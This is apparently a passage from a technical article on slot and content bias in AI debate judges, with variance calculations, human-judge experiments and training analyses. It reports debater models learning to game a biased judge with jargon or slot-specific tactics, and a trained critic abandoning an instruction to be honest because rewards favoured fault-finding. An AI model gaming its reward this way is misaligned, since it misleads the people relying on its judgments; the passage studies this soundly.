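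If the judge instead always gives the same verdict on the same version, d is 0.5 or −0.5 on every debate where it flips and 0 on the others, so the mean of d² is a quarter of its flip rate. A mean of 0.04 then corresponds to flips on 16% of debates. The models in *BayesJudge* ran at temperature 0, and their flip counts imply a mean d² of about 0.03 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

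For a fully repeatable judge with the same accuracy and flip rate, almost all the variance lies between debates, so V is 0.17. A single random order still gives 2.31. Two random-order readings give 2.28 because half of the second readings repeat the first. Using both orders gives 2.04. The gain is much smaller here, and nearly all of it comes from the opposite order.

Lowering a judge's temperature pushes it towards this second case. Feng, Meng and colleagues measured this in Qwen3.6-27B as it compared pairs of answers. At a temperature of 1, two readings with the same prompt and order disagreed about 35% of the time. At 0, they disagreed about 0.6% of the time, but the measured effect of the slot rose from 0.055 to 0.178. This measure is twice the mean d² for a judge that must choose between two answers. It rose because a weak preference for a slot becomes a certain choice when the model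 always gives its most likely verdict. A researcher who runs a judge at temperature 0 therefore has little reason to repeat an order and more reason to use both.

The rule for a fixed number of calls also becomes harder to satisfy. A repeatable judge with 70% accuracy would have to change its verdict when the order is swapped on more than 42% of debates before judging half the debates in both orders gave a lower-variance estimate than judging all of them in one order.

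With human judges, a verdict may cost more than a debate. Khan and colleagues' study took over a thousand hours of paid judging. If a debate costs 1 unit and a verdict 10, with everything else as in the table, a single random order still comes to 2.31. Two random readings are worse, at 2.52, while both orders of one transcript give 2.10 and a new debate for the second order gives 2.09. Assigning exactly half the questions to each order can give a lower figure than any of these. If d is 0.2 on every question, so that the mean of d² is still 0.04, single readings with exact halves give 1.87.

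### Why two studies gave different advice

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues recommended judging every debate in both orders. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested the recommendation and concluded that randomizing the position of the answers was enough. Their results are compatible despite the conflicting advice, because the two teams meant different things by judging in a single order.

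Kenton and colleagues, citing private communication, report that Khan and colleagues' single-order setting always put the correct answer first. Accuracy in that setting therefore estimated q1, while accuracy from judging in both orders estimates m. Switching to both orders removes a fixed error of d, so accuracy should change clearly for a judge with a strong slot bias.

Kenton and colleagues randomized the order in their single-order setting, so both of their settings estimate m. If having the other answer first doesn't change the quality of the arguments, the two settings have the same expected accuracy and should differ only in noise. Consistent with this, they found no significant difference in mean accuracy and a minor reduction in variance.

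They also looked at the average position of the chosen answer, which is 1 for a judge that always picks the first and 2 for one that always picks the second. Their judges often favoured one position, and did so more strongly in debates than in the other methods they tested, such as answering the question without any debaters. Using both orders made this average less variable but left it unchanged, as expected, since a second reading doesn't change the judge's preference for a position. The judge in the running example would have an average position of 1.19 under either method.

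The test by Kenton and colleagues supports randomizing over a fixed order, but the small reduction in variance doesn't show that a second reading of a finished debate is a poor use of compute. If verdicts depend mostly on the question, as with the repeatable judge above, a second verdict on the same question adds little whichever order it uses. They also generated a new debate for the reverse order. Their standard debates used the best of four drafts for each argument, so a second debate would take 24 more drafts, whereas swapping the finished transcript would take none. In the compute example, regenerating the debate reduces the product of compute and variance by only about a tenth, while rereading the same transcript nearly halves it.

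### A test with equal budgets

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared balanced, random and fixed orders using the same number of judge calls for each. Their judges scored single texts instead of debates, picking the best-fitting description from a list of five, one for each score from 1 to 5. Some models favour descriptions near the top of the list and others favour those near the bottom, so the score can depend on the order of the list.

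Each judge scored every text ten times under each method, and the researchers averaged the ten scores:

- The balanced method used ten orders in which every score appeared exactly twice in each position.
- The random method drew ten orders at random.
- The fixed method listed the scores from 1 to 5 all ten times.

Six open-weight models each judged two collections of human-rated texts, one of stories and one of news summaries. This gave 12 comparisons of how closely each method's scores correlated with the human ratings.

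The balanced and random methods did not differ significantly in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the balanced method's correlation was about 0.015 higher. The balanced method beat the fixed method in 8 of the 12 cases, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never did significantly worse. The gains were clearest for the judges with the strongest position bias.

The judges ran at temperature 0, and reading the fixed order ten times instead of once gave only 8% of the improvement that ten balanced orders gave. Three balanced orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. For these judges, the improvement came mostly from the new orders, as the calculation for a repeatable judge predicts.

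Xu and colleagues conclude that exact balance adds little to random ordering and that the improvement comes from reduced variance. The first conclusion follows from their results, but reduced variance is only part of the explanation. Random ordering also removes the fixed error on average, so a tie between random and balanced orders doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing bias and how much from reducing noise.

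The tie also depends on having ten readings. With K readings of a debate, balancing the two slot orders lowers the variance by d²/K compared with random orders. For a d² of 0.04, the difference is 0.004 with ten readings and 0.02 with two. Exact balance therefore matters more with only two readings than it did in this experiment.

A fixed order can distort rankings more than the correlations suggest. When several models wrote answers to the same prompt, the balanced and fixed methods produced different top choices on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the weakest average position bias, the top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

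### Error bars for paired verdicts

Judging 100 debates in both orders produces 200 verdicts but still covers only 100 debates. If the captain debate is unusually easy, both of its verdicts are likely to be right, and the second one adds little information about how the judge would do on other debates. Treating the verdicts as 200 independent results usually makes the error bars too narrow.

The solution is to average the judge's two verdicts on each debate into one score, with half a point if only one is right, before calculating anything else. Suppose that in 100 debates, the judge is right in both orders on 60, in only one order on 20 and in neither on 20. The average score is 0.70. The scores have a variance of about 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.78.

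Treating the 200 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 64% to 76%. To justify an interval that narrow, the researcher would need roughly 50 more debates.

Treating the verdicts as independent can also make the error bars too wide. The variance of a pair's score is (M(1 − M) + V − mean d²)/2, and assuming independence leaves out V and the mean of d². The error bars are therefore too narrow when V is larger than the mean of d² and too wide when it is smaller. In the running example, where every debate is alike and the slot bias is strong, they would be too wide by more than a quarter. Calculating the error bars from pair scores gives the right width in both cases, without the need to estimate V or d.

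In most of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked each question twice with the answers switched, and they averaged the two results before calculating the confidence interval, even though the two debates had different transcripts. Averaging is still necessary when the debate is regenerated, because an easy question is easy in both debates.

Sometimes the unit of analysis should be larger than a pair of verdicts. In their larger sets of questions, Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions about the same story, and a story with a misleading plot could affect all five. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data to measure how much it varies, can account for this if it resamples whole stories, with all their questions and both verdicts on each. When Xu and colleagues tested the order in which a judge rates several qualities of one text, they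 similarly resampled whole texts instead of individual ratings.

A researcher comparing two debate formats on the same questions should subtract one format's score from the other's on each question and calculate the error bar from these differences. Hard questions lower both scores, so the effect of difficulty largely cancels. If each debate gets only one reading, both formats should also use the same slot order on a given question, so that a slot effect that is equal in the two formats cancels too.

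Readers should also check what the error bars in a published chart represent. In one of Khan and colleagues' charts of judge accuracy, the bars show how much accuracy changes with the position of the answers. Short bars in that chart mean the judge has little position bias, but its measured accuracy could still be off by several points because there were only 47 questions.

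## When the bias follows what an answer says

Judging a debate in both slot orders corrects a bias only if swapping the answers changes which one the bias favors. Suppose D2, who defends the wrong answer about the captain, writes that the ship received "a command-level redirection directive", while D1 writes that the engine is losing pressure. If the judge mistakes technical language for expertise, D2 benefits in either slot.

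### A push with the same sign in both orders

Let γ (gamma) be the amount that content bias adds to the judge's log-odds for the correct answer. It is positive if the correct answer's side has more of the features the judge likes, and negative if the wrong answer's side has more. If both debaters use the same amount of jargon, a judge who likes jargon favours neither, and γ is 0.

The slot term changes sign when the answers change slots, but γ doesn't:

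- correct answer first: log-odds = θ + β + γ
- correct answer second: log-odds = θ − β + γ

Half the difference between these is still β, so a swap still measures slot bias correctly. But their average is now θ + γ instead of θ.

In the running example, θ is 0.5 and β is 1.5. If γ is −0.8, the log-odds that the judge picks the correct answer are 1.2 when it comes first and −1.8 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 76.9% and 14.2%. The average is 45.5%, down from 57.5% without content bias. The wrong answer wins more verdicts even though the correct answer has better arguments and appears in each position equally often. This happens whenever a content bias against the correct answer is stronger than the merit of its arguments.

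The researcher can't discover this from the swap. A judge with no content bias would produce the same two percentages in a debate where the wrong answer had slightly better arguments (θ = −0.3). The two measurements determine β and the sum θ + γ, but any way of dividing that sum between θ and γ fits them equally well. Taking more readings only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. Paired-comparison models with an order term have the same limitation, because an answer's score includes whatever the judge likes about it, whether or not the judge has a good reason.

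### Consistent and wrong

If the two verdicts are independent, this judge is right in both orders in 10.9% of debates and wrong in both in 19.9%, so about 65% of the consistent pairs are wrong. The odds that a consistent pair is right are e^(2(θ + γ)), or about 0.55 to 1 here. Slot bias still cancels out of these odds, but content bias doesn't.

The rules for settling flips also stop working. They make the final decision follow the judge's average preference more closely, which makes errors more likely when that preference is for the wrong answer.

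| What happens after a flip | Right decisions, γ = 0 | Right decisions, γ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 57.5% | 45.5% |
| Same judge reads again in a random order | 62.5% | 42.4% |
| Judge with no slot bias but the same content bias reads | 65.8% | 40.4% |
| Abstain (accuracy on the debates decided) | 73.1% | 35.4% |

The order of the rules reverses from one column to the other. Averaging the judge's exact log-odds, which would pick the correct answer every time without content bias, would now pick the wrong one every time.

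### How a balanced test set hides the bias

Suppose a researcher tests the judge on many questions, with the jargon on the correct side in half of them and on the wrong side in the rest. The judge's accuracy, averaged over both orders, is 69.6% on the first half, where γ is +0.8, and 45.5% on the second, where γ is −0.8. Overall accuracy is 57.6%, almost the same as the 57.5% the judge would score without content bias.

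A careful researcher might create this balance on purpose, so that the judge can't score well by picking whichever side uses more jargon. That makes the overall accuracy fairer, but it hides that the judge leans towards the wrong answer on half the questions.

The balance may not hold for other questions. In some subjects, the popular misconception may sound more technical than the truth. If the wrong side had the jargon in 80% of debates, the same judge would be right only about 50% of the time.

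### Four styles of argument in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, measured content bias in people. Language models debated four detective stories, with one debater accusing the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debater gave a factual account of the case, then an accusation, then a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

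The researchers made one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one fact from its opening and weighs later evidence against it.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms that add no evidence.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two explanations.
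- **Verbosity:** the debater argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

They applied each style to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, and made two versions of each. This gave 16 manipulated debates per story and, including the plain ones, 68 debates in all.

Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for siding with the culprit's accuser. The researchers excluded 29 of the 400 participants for reading too fast and two for failing a question about the story. That left 369, of whom 297 judged a manipulated debate and 72 judged a plain one.

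When the manipulation was on the first speaker's side, 66.9% of judges picked the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when it was on the second speaker's side. The researchers report half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points).

The shift is about 0.37 in log-odds. A content bias of that size against the correct answer would lower the average in the running example from 57.5% to 52.0%. It would reverse the judge's preference only in close debates, where an unbiased judge would be right less than about 59% of the time.

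However, judges picked the first speaker in 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more often than when the first speaker's side was manipulated, so the manipulations seem to have helped only the second speaker. This could be chance, because the plain group had only 72 judges, but it leaves open whether the styles work equally well for both sides, as the researchers assumed in their analysis.

The results for single styles are much less certain, because only 72 to 76 people judged each one.

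| Style | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant, and the experiment found no evidence that the styles differ in strength. Verbosity has the largest estimated shift, but it is also the least clear case of bias, because an extra reason backed by facts from the story should move a fair judge a little.

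### What the screening does to the estimate

The researchers screened the manipulated debates that the models wrote. Six language models judged each one and its plain version. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated it again.

The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on a model judge. A debater who just used more jargon would probably gain less. The effect also seems to depend heavily on the draft. In the story about a stolen trophy, five of the six models sided with the culprit's accuser in the plain debate. When the other side used jargon, four still did in one draft and none did in the other.

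The screening also makes it harder to attribute the effect to the styles themselves. Rewriting a speech until it changes a judge's mind may make it more persuasive even if nobody asks for jargon or fallacies. To separate the effects of style and screening, the researchers would need another set of debates, in which they rewrote one side's speeches plainly and screened them the same way.

The design may also have made the manipulations look more effective than they would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers rewrote the manipulated side but left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent answered the accusation planned for the other side without seeing its wording, and so couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because opponents do this. The experiment shows that people can be swayed by these styles when nobody objects to them, but an opponent's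 objections might reduce the effect.

Swapping the slots would correct this bias much less, because the manipulated speeches move with the answer they defend. If the style adds 0.37 to that answer's log-odds in one slot, it adds 0.37 in the other, so averaging the log-odds leaves the 0.37 in place.

A role swap could help if the style were one debater's habit. If D1 writes in jargon whichever answer it defends, the jargon supports a1 in one debate and a2 in the other. When the researcher compares the answers, the effect of the jargon then cancels out, like the effect of D1's skill, though it would still make D1 look like the better debater. If both debaters use more jargon for one answer than for the other, a role swap makes no difference.

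### Did the first speaker have an advantage?

Speaking order also had a large effect in the detective experiment. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Judges also picked the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

The researchers say their design separates speaking order from correctness, but each story had a fixed order, so differences between the stories could explain the result. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Those last two stories had the same speaking order but still differed by 22 points, about as much as the supposed effect of order.

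The figures for the manipulated side are just as hard to interpret, because the first speaker won 61% of all verdicts. Judges may have preferred whoever spoke first, or the first speakers may have had the easier case in these stories.

A presentation swap could help settle this. The debaters replied to planned accusations instead of each other's wording, so the researchers could probably exchange the two speeches within each stage without making the debate incoherent. New judges could then read every story in both orders.

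### Beliefs that favour one answer

A judge may also favour an answer because it fits what the judge already believes. This bias is hard to distinguish from an advantage from the debater's own beliefs. Carro and colleagues studied that advantage in their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion.

The researchers asked each of their four debater models 300 questions, five times each, and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. In the simultaneous debates, all four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the answer they believed than when they argued against it.

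Their arguments for those answers weren't better, at least by another model's ratings. GPT-5-chat compared unlabeled pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief on the same question. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that, as in people, arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that the comparison holds for language models.

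The judge's own beliefs could explain why the lower-rated arguments won. If the judge and both debaters believe the same answer, the debater that defends it will win more often even if its belief doesn't affect how it argues. A better test would have two models, one that believes an answer and one that doesn't, defend that answer against the same opponent.

The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same answer. If the judge had chosen at random, the more common answer would have received about 58%. Most verdicts stayed the same when the slots and the debaters' roles were exchanged, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

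That much agreement isn't necessarily bias. One of their dilemmas is whether a trial judge should accept a bribe, and a good judge of the debate would presumably give the same answer 24 times. The questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't separate θ from γ.

### A short history of length

Researchers have worried about length since they began using language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested three models with an attack designed to exploit verbosity bias. GPT-4 resisted it much better than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, though none was immune.

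In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported strong biases in their model judges and set strict word limits for the debaters to control for length.

By 2026, the bias toward longer answers seemed much smaller. For each of their 21 judges, Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 is the maximum. The highest was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They recommend no longer treating verbosity as a leading concern in standard comparisons of answer pairs.

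Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the finding covers one set of instructions to the judge and one set of answers. A correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for what longer answers contain. If the longer answers were slightly worse, a biased judge's preference for length and its judgment of quality could offset each other, leaving the correlation close to 0. Norman and colleagues didn't lengthen or shorten any answers, which would have tested the effect of length more directly.

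### When slot bias and content bias mix

Some biases depend on both the slot and the content, such as a slot bias that grows when the two answers are close in quality. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on both JudgeBench and the easier MT-Bench, and seven had a flip rate at least 1.5 times as high on JudgeBench. This bias still cancels over the two orders, because the answers are equally close in either order and so the slot's effect is equally strong for both.

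If the slot effect is stronger for one answer than for the other, half the difference is left over and acts like part of γ.

Anchoring can depend on both the order of presentation and what a side says. People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, and swapping the presentation order changes which side supplies it. But in the detective debates, the manipulated side also kept reminding the judge of its chosen fact. Those reminders would stay with that side after a swap.

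Content bias can also make a debate look close when it isn't. If the correct answer has much better arguments (θ = 2) and the judge has the usual slot bias of 1.5, the judge is right 79.7% of the time over both orders and flips in 38% of debates. Adding a content bias of −2 completely offsets the better arguments, so the judge is right half the time and flips in 70% of debates. A researcher who saw this many flips might conclude that the judge has a slot bias and that the arguments are about equal. The researcher would be right about the slot bias but wrong about the arguments, since an unbiased judge would pick the correct answer 88% of the time.

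### Looking for the bias with known answers

To find content bias, the researcher needs information that the pair of verdicts doesn't contain, and the most obvious source is known answers. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set doesn't show the bias, but when the questions are split by which side used more jargon, accuracy is 69.6% in one group and 45.5% in the other.

Smaller biases take more data to detect. If the judge's bias toward jargon were 0.37, as in the detective debates, the two groups would score 63.0% and 52.0%. If the judge read each debate once, in a random order, a researcher would need about 310 debates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

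The researcher also has to know which feature to look for. Debates that the judge gets wrong in both orders are a good place to look for candidates. If the winning arguments in these debates tend to be more confident or more technical than the losing ones, the researcher can split a new set of questions by that feature. The questions have to be new because any set of transcripts will contain some patterns by chance.

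A gap between the groups doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Jargon may be more common on the correct side in subjects where the correct answer is also easier to defend, and then even a fair judge would do better on that group. A judge may also have different biases on questions with known answers than on those where a supervisor needs help. And questions like the moral dilemmas have no known answers to use.

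### Altering one feature on either side

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the feature directly. The researcher makes two versions of one debate, one with jargon in the case for a1 and the other with jargon in the case for a2. If jargon adds 0.8 to the judge's log-odds for the side that uses it, then, ignoring slot bias, the log-odds for the correct answer are θ + 0.8 in one version and θ − 0.8 in the other. Half the difference is the strength of the bias, and the average is θ. This is the same calculation as for slots, except that the researcher swaps the jargon instead of the answers' positions.

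Judging both versions in both slot orders gives four readings. These are the results for the running example:

| Jargon in the case for | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.943 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| The wrong answer | 0.769 | 0.142 | 0.455 |

Comparing the columns shows the slot bias, and comparing the rows shows the content bias. The row averages differ by 24 points, so the shift, calculated as in the detective experiment, is 12 points. The researcher can measure this without knowing whether a1 is right, by comparing how often a1 wins in the two versions.

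The method depends on changing the feature without changing the merit of the argument, which is harder than moving an argument to another slot. Removing half the words from a speech may remove evidence, and replacing a technical term may make a claim less precise. The verbosity condition in the detective debates had this problem, since it added a reason along with the extra words. Rewriting one speech can also make it inconsistent with the other. If D1 quotes D2's phrase about a redirection directive and the researcher then removes that phrase from D2's speech, D1 appears to have invented the quote.

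Each such experiment also tests only the features the researcher thought of. A judge that passes a test for jargon bias may still favour confident claims or answers that resemble something it has read before.

### Word limits, quotations and warnings to the judge

Researchers can try to limit what triggers a bias instead of measuring the bias. Khan and colleagues allow each of the two debaters 150 words per argument over three rounds, so a debate has at most 900 words. In consultancy, the single advocate gets 300 words per argument, so that the judge reads about the same amount under either method.

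Limiting length is easy and doesn't require known answers, but one side can still write 75 words and the other 150. It also does nothing about jargon or false confidence, and a tight limit can hurt the side that needs more words. D2 can claim in one sentence that new orders arrived, while D1 may need a paragraph to show from the ship's log that they couldn't have. The limit would then reduce a content bias towards long arguments, but it would also reduce θ.

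A remedy that makes merit count for more can work alongside a limit. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a tool checks every quotation against the story and marks the ones that match, and the judge is told to trust only those. This puts a debater with a confident style but no support in the text at a disadvantage, although a genuine quotation can still mislead when taken out of context.

Having an opponent may also help. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. One explanation is that two copies of the same model use similar rhetoric, so most of its effect cancels and the judge decides on the evidence, while a lone consultant's rhetoric has nothing to offset it. This protection fails if a persuasive style happens to suit the wrong answer better, or if debaters learn during training which features win.

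The detective experiment gives little reason to expect that warning judges about rhetoric would help much. After giving their verdicts, about 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side.

Judges who named the manipulated side as biased had picked it less often than the other judges, 48% of the time against 63%. They may have resisted the manipulation because they noticed it, or they may have decided against that side first and called it biased afterwards. They were about as accurate as the other judges, at 52% against 51%. The manipulated side accused the true culprit in about half the debates, so a judge who simply distrusts that side will reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

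Judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But most of that advantage came from the story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. The researchers suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, such as whether the evidence supports each claim and whether a debater has answered the other's objections, but they haven't yet tested whether these help.

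## Using exchanges when debaters are trained

When verdicts are used as training rewards, a judge who favors jargon teaches the debaters to use more of it. Slot bias affects training differently. Debaters usually can't choose their slot, so a bonus for going first gives them no reason to write one speech instead of another. The bonus does harm mainly when the trainer compares a speech that had it with one that didn't.

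*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the weaknesses of rewards that AI models supply. Exchanging slots or roles can make these rewards fairer and less noisy, but can't make them reward the right things.

### A fair game can still reward bad arguments

A debate is a zero-sum game if one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the second speaker wins 60% of debates when both sides play as well as they can. The second speaker's expected score is then 0.2, and the first speaker's is −0.2. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, each debater's expected score is ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.

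Game theorists call this symmetrization. In 1950, David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker described ways to turn any two-player zero-sum game into a symmetric one. The easiest way to do so in a debate is to assign the roles at random.

Each debater now needs a plan with two parts, s for speaking first and t for speaking second. Let A(s, t) be the first speaker's expected payoff when the first speaker follows s and the second follows t. If D1's plan is (s1, t1) and D2's is (s2, t2), D1's expected payoff is

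½A(s1, t2) − ½A(s2, t1).

When both debaters use the same plan, the two terms cancel. D2 could use any plan D1 chooses, so D1 can't guarantee itself more than zero. The same is true of D2, so the game has a value of zero and favours neither player.

But s1 appears only in the first term and t1 only in the second, so the coin toss doesn't change D1's best strategy for speaking first or for speaking second. The same arguments therefore still win, even though symmetrization makes the contest fair.

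Suppose D1 and D2 defend equally strong answers, and each can either argue plainly or replace some evidence with jargon. Losing the evidence costs a debater 0.3 in log-odds, but the judge's content bias towards jargon adds 0.8, for a net gain of 0.5. The judge also has a slot bias of 1.5, and the slots are random. These are D1's chances of winning:

| | D2 argues plainly | D2 uses jargon |
|---|---|---|
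| D1 argues plainly | 50% | 42.5% |
| D1 uses jargon | 57.5% | 50% |

The game is symmetric, but each debater does better with jargon whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and each wins half the debates, while the judge gets less evidence from both. Plain argument is the best strategy only if the lost evidence hurts a debater by more than the 0.8 that jargon gains. An opponent who points out what the jargon is hiding could make the loss that large.

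Removing the slot bias would make the problem slightly worse. A debater who used jargon against an opponent who didn't would win 62.2% of the time instead of 57.5%. Slot bias weakens the reward for both tricks and good arguments, so training without it reinforces both more strongly.

In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues saw rewards override an instruction to be honest. They told the critic model, Bob, to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it according to the share of judge votes against the solver, Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, by which time it had learned the same fault-finding behaviour as a critic told only to make the strongest case against the solution.

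### One training step with a swapped pair

A common way to train a debater is to have it write several speeches for the same point in a debate, compare their rewards, and make those with higher rewards more likely. Suppose D1 writes two speeches, x and y, for the failing engine. Speech x gives the correct answer a merit of θ = 0.5, and speech y gives it θ = 0. D2's speech is the same in both cases, the judge has the usual slot bias of 1.5, and the reward is the probability the judge gives a1.

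| Slot of x | Slot of y | Reward for x | Reward for y | Lead of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.881 | 0.818 | 6 points |
| Second | Second | 0.269 | 0.182 | 9 points |
| First | Second | 0.881 | 0.182 | 70 points |
| Second | First | 0.269 | 0.818 | −55 points |
| Both, averaged | Both, averaged | 0.575 | 0.500 | 7.5 points |

If the trainer tosses a separate coin for each speech, the first four rows are equally likely. Their average is the correct 7.5 points, but a quarter of the time the training step rewards the worse speech by a wide margin. The lead has a standard deviation of 44 points, about six times its average. Scoring both speeches in both orders removes all this noise.

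Another remedy, which needs no extra judging, is for the trainer to toss one coin and use the same order for both speeches. Only the first two rows can then occur, so the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

Rewards based on single verdicts are noisier, because the judge's choice is partly random. With one verdict per speech, the standard deviation is 70 points with separate coins and 55 with a shared one. With two verdicts per speech, one in each order, it is 39. In this example, the shared coin and the swapped pair are equally precise for the same number of verdicts. The swapped pair needs half as many speeches, so it is the better choice when writing a debate takes more compute than judging it.

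In a zero-sum game, D2's reward is 1 minus D1's, so the same errors affect both debaters' rewards with opposite signs. In self-play, where one model argues both sides, the average reward is always one half, so a trainer can't use it to detect these errors.

### Debaters that can see their slot

A debater that can tell which slot it has can learn to argue differently in each. Suppose jargon impresses the judge in the first speech it reads but slightly irritates it in the second, adding 0.8 to the debater's log-odds of winning in the first slot and subtracting 0.2 in the second. Jargon also takes the place of evidence, which lowers the log-odds by 0.3 in either slot. Against an opponent of equal merit who uses no jargon, switching to jargon raises the debater's chance of winning from 81.8% to 88.1% in the first slot and lowers it from 18.2% to 11.9% in the second.

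Jargon helps a debater when it comes first and hurts it equally when it comes second, so a debater that can't see its slot gains nothing from jargon on average. If it can see its slot, it will use jargon only when it comes first, which will raise its overall win rate by about 3 percentage points.

The trainer can keep a debater from learning to tailor its speeches to its slot by leaving the slot out of its instructions, as Khan and colleagues did in their static debates. Scoring each speech in both orders also works, even if the debater finds out its slot, because the reward then depends on how the same speech does in both slots. Neither measure helps against jargon that impresses the judge in either slot.

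When debaters speak in turn, the trainer can't hide the speaking order from them, because a debater has to know whether there is a speech to answer. Each debater should therefore practise both positions. A debater that has only spoken first may reply badly, and a later test with the order reversed would then measure its lack of practice as well as the judge's bias.

Practising in both slots also gives the debater more to learn from. In the running example, a small improvement in merit raises the chance of winning almost twice as much in the second slot as in the first, where the judge already picks the correct answer 88% of the time. A debater that always had the favoured slot would earn little extra reward by arguing better.

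### How debate-training studies handled order and sides

The early training studies randomized the order. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of the language model Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. One model wrote a single argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The judge saw the answers in random order, and the published pseudocode includes only one judgment per debate, with no second judgment in the swapped order.

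The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the letters A and B before their conversion to probabilities, which equals the log-odds of one letter against the other. In the log-odds model, the slot adds the same β to this reward whatever the speech contains. The rewards for two speeches in the same slot therefore differ by exactly the speeches' difference in merit and content bias, and the slot doesn't shrink that gap as it does with probabilities. Speeches in different slots are still hard to compare.

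In Radhakrishnan's published transcripts, the debaters refer to the answers by letter, so they knew which letter they were defending. They could have learned to argue differently for A and for B, but the update doesn't report a test of this.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on two-round simultaneous debates. They used a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw the debaters in random order.

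To get these pairs, they had one debater write two speeches at each of its turns while its opponent wrote one. The debate branched after each pair, producing four transcripts and three pairs of speeches. They ran this twice per question and drew pairs from both sides. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side, averaged over the transcripts that contained the speech.

The paper doesn't report whether the training debates were judged in both orders, or whether the four transcripts of a debate shared one order. Whether they shared one could matter a great deal, because the method multiplies the difference in confidence between two speeches by 7 and converts the result into a target preference with the logistic function. If the judge had the slot bias of the running example, and the better speech came second while the worse one came first, the target would be a 98% preference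 for the worse speech. With both orders averaged, it would be a 63% preference for the better one. The trained judge may have had much less slot bias, and random errors partly average out over thousands of pairs.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, which handles a constant slot effect most neatly. The resulting debater won 76% of debates against the version that had not been trained to win, but only 42% against one trained on plain confidence, so this reward was not the best in practice.

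The debaters were tested in two debates with their roles swapped, and a model won if the judge's average confidence in it over the two was above 50%. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts.

The debaters' win rates under the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which were trained to persuade without an opponent. This suggests that the debaters learned more than the quirks of one judge, although both judges could share a bias.

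By 2026, Kenton and colleagues were training debaters in fixed roles, with Alice always first and Bob second. Swapping the order of presentation wouldn't make sense because the criticism would come before the solution, and the paper reports no such swap. One model learns both roles, so it practices both positions. In the two-turn version, each role gets about half of each training batch.

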